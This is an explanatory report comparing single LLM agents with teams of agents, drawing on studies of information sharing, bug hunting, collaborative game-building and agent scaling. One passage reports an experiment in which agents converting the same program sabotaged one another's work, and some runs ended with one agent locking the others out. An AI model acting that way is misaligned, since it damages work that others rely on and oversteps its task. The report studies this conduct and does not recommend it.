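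They also tested whether it helps for one agent to ask for what it needs before another sends information. One agent had an error code, and another had a manual with an entry for each code. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the team answered all 100 cases when the first agent began by sending the code. It answered 74 when the second agent, not knowing the code, had to send as much of the manual as would fit. Asking first made no difference when a more compact encoding let a small manual fit into one message.

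*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also found an advantage in asking for information. Two agents had to sort objects into bins, and each knew only some of the rules. Agents that could only ask for information generally succeeded more often than agents that could only volunteer it, since much of what agents volunteered was redundant or irrelevant to their partner. With the strongest model trained for the study, agents that could do both did best.

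A complete message can still fail if the recipient misreads it. In Chu and Shen's largest test, a 1,024-entry manual fit into 256 tokens, but the recipient answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when it could reason for eight times as long. Sending everything means the sender doesn't have to select the right facts, but it leaves more work for the recipient.

### Searching together and building together

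Some work divides so easily that agents can cooperate without depending on one another. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Each had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, other agents each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating.

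| | Coordinated group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Where they searched | Anywhere in the 15 programs | Assigned parts of the core code |

The group found almost 13 times as many flaws with about four times as many tokens, but the two searches covered different code. Roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code. Within the core code, Anthropic judged that the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. The group's main advantage was probably its freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find. Its agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. An experiment that gave both teams the same budget and code would show how much communication contributed.

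The group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, with 12 appearing in both sets. The group therefore found more than half of what the independent agents did, and the other nine flaws would increase its total by about 3%. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but the overlap is small mostly because the group found so many more flaws.

In this search, an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil anyone else's work. Building a program is harder to divide because each part has to work with the others. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a browser-based fantasy game, and measured how many of the agents' proposed changes ended up in the shared program and how much the agents worked on files that other agents had also written.

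Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. The 80-agent team for each of these models proposed about 900 or more changes and completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes into the program, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents completed a high proportion of their changes while also doing substantial work on the same files.

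Assigning roles, such as programmer and play tester, made little difference, and neither did appointing one agent as chief executive. All the games were bad. They ran at speeds unsuitable for people, and their interfaces were baffling. So neither staying apart to avoid conflict nor sharing work was enough to produce a good game.

Agents that don't know one another's instructions can also mistake a conflict for an attack. In another Anthropic experiment, three agents each had orders to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and sabotaged one another's work. In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed on a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement.

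Dividing a smaller coding job can also reduce performance. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared the work, and the pair did worse than one agent working alone.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures in more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work into 14 kinds, in three groups. Faults in the system's design, such as unclear roles, accounted for 44.2% of failures, faults between agents for 32.3%, and faulty checking for 23.5%. The faults between agents included withholding information, ignoring what another agent had sent, and failing to ask when something was unclear. Isolation would make withholding information and failing to ask permanent, because isolated agents cannot communicate. Letting agents exchange messages is not enough to prevent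 these faults, because an agent still has to recognise what the others need to know. The records come from older models, so the proportions may be different now.

### The agent-scaling study

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team across nine models and six benchmarks. Every arrangement had the same total budget, so each member of a team had a smaller budget than an agent working alone.

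| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Average turns | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents whose outputs a program joins together | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Agents directed by a coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| A coordinator plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in records of the runs. Its figures of 17 for isolated agents and about four for teams with a coordinator don't mean that they made 17 and four times as many errors as one agent. The isolated agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's rate of 53.4%, and teams with a coordinator failed about as often as the single agent. Once Kim and colleagues had accounted for other features of the teams, such as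 their efficiency, error amplification by itself did not significantly predict performance.

Nothing compared the separate agents' outputs or chose among them, so the system made no use of their independence. Their poor result is therefore not evidence against voting.

The averages also mask large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, a coordinator raised the completion rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study news and regulation while others studied the company's filings and its operations. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, the rate fell from 56.8% for one agent to 28.2% with a coordinator and 17.0% for separate agents. A single agent would look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object. The coordinated team assigned the recipe and the inventory to two other agents, although the third could have checked both itself.

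A single agent's success rate was the best predictor of whether a team would help. When one agent alone succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents usually lowered performance. On two further sets of tasks, this rule correctly predicted the effect for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, calls the threshold a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle. The threshold applies to teams with a fixed budget. The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

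### A staged design

A system can isolate agents for part of a task and let them communicate for the rest. Suppose a payment service starts failing at 14:05, five minutes after a software update. Three agents investigate, and all of them know about the update. The first also has network logs showing that database connections have been slow since 13:50. The second has hardware readings showing that the database's disk filled up at 13:48. The third has the error reports, a few of which come from servers that had not yet received the update.

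1. **Separate first answers.** Each agent names the likeliest cause and lists the facts it used and any it could not explain. The system saves these answers before it passes anything on. All three agents blame the update.
2. **Evidence before verdicts.** A program sends each agent the facts that the others listed, copied directly from the logs, but not their answers. Each agent may then ask the others questions, and they reply. The second agent, for example, asks when the connections became slow.
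3. **Second answers.** Each agent decides again without seeing the others' decisions. All three now blame the full disk.
4. **A fresh check.** A new session of a different model receives the original question, the logs and the proposed cause, but not the votes or the arguments. It frees some disk space on a test copy of the system and checks whether payments go through.

The first vote was unanimous but wrong because no agent had enough evidence to answer. Agreement between isolated agents is useful only if each could have reached the right answer from its own evidence. The second vote was also unanimous, but by then all three agents were relying on the same facts, so a wrong timestamp in the hardware readings could have misled them all. The test in the last stage does not rely on those readings.

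HiddenBench's two-round exchange is the strongest support for this design. It resembles the second and third stages, though its agents could see which option was leading. None of these experiments tested all four stages together.

### What the stages cost

With three agents, the design takes 13 calls to a model: three first answers, three sets of questions, three sets of replies, three second answers and one check. A single agent might need only one. The calls within each stage can run at the same time, but each stage takes as long as its slowest call. If one call in ten takes longer than 30 seconds, each of the first four stages has a 27% chance of taking longer than 30 seconds.

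The amount of reading grows faster than the number of calls, because every agent reads what all the others have written. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for debates in which *K* agents talk for *T* rounds and read one another's latest messages. Such a debate uses as many tokens as this number of separate answers:

*K* · *T* + (*T* − 1) · *K* · (*K* − 1) · *r*

Here *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one prompt and answer. If prompts and answers are equally long, *r* is 0.5, and three rounds of discussion use as many tokens as 15 separate answers with three agents, or 63 with seven.

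Information can also go missing between stages. If the right answer depends on three facts and each has an 80% chance of appearing on an agent's list, all three will appear only 51% of the time. Agents can send everything instead, but then recipients have more to read and are more likely to miss what matters. The checker doesn't see the agents' arguments, so it may spend time on an explanation they have already ruled out.

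### When a single agent is better

If all the evidence fits into one agent's context and the agent has permission to read it, dividing the evidence creates an avoidable problem for the team. In the Llama test with divided criteria, a single agent with all the criteria was far more accurate than the debating team and used 777 tokens instead of 23,604. One agent is also likely to do better when each step depends on the last, as in the Minecraft task, or when it already succeeds so often that a team would add little.

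A team of agents may be too slow even when it is about as accurate as a single agent. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* compared the two on decisions for a simulated Mars rover. The team had separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning, while the single agent had the full description of the situation. The team took much longer and used many more tokens, and the difference in decision accuracy was not statistically significant.

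A team makes more sense when the evidence is too long for one context, when confidentiality rules prevent any one agent from reading it all, or when several searches must run at once to meet a deadline. If the only concern is that one agent might be wrong, a designer can give that agent all the evidence and send its answer to one fresh checker. This takes two calls instead of 13, and no fact has to pass between investigators.
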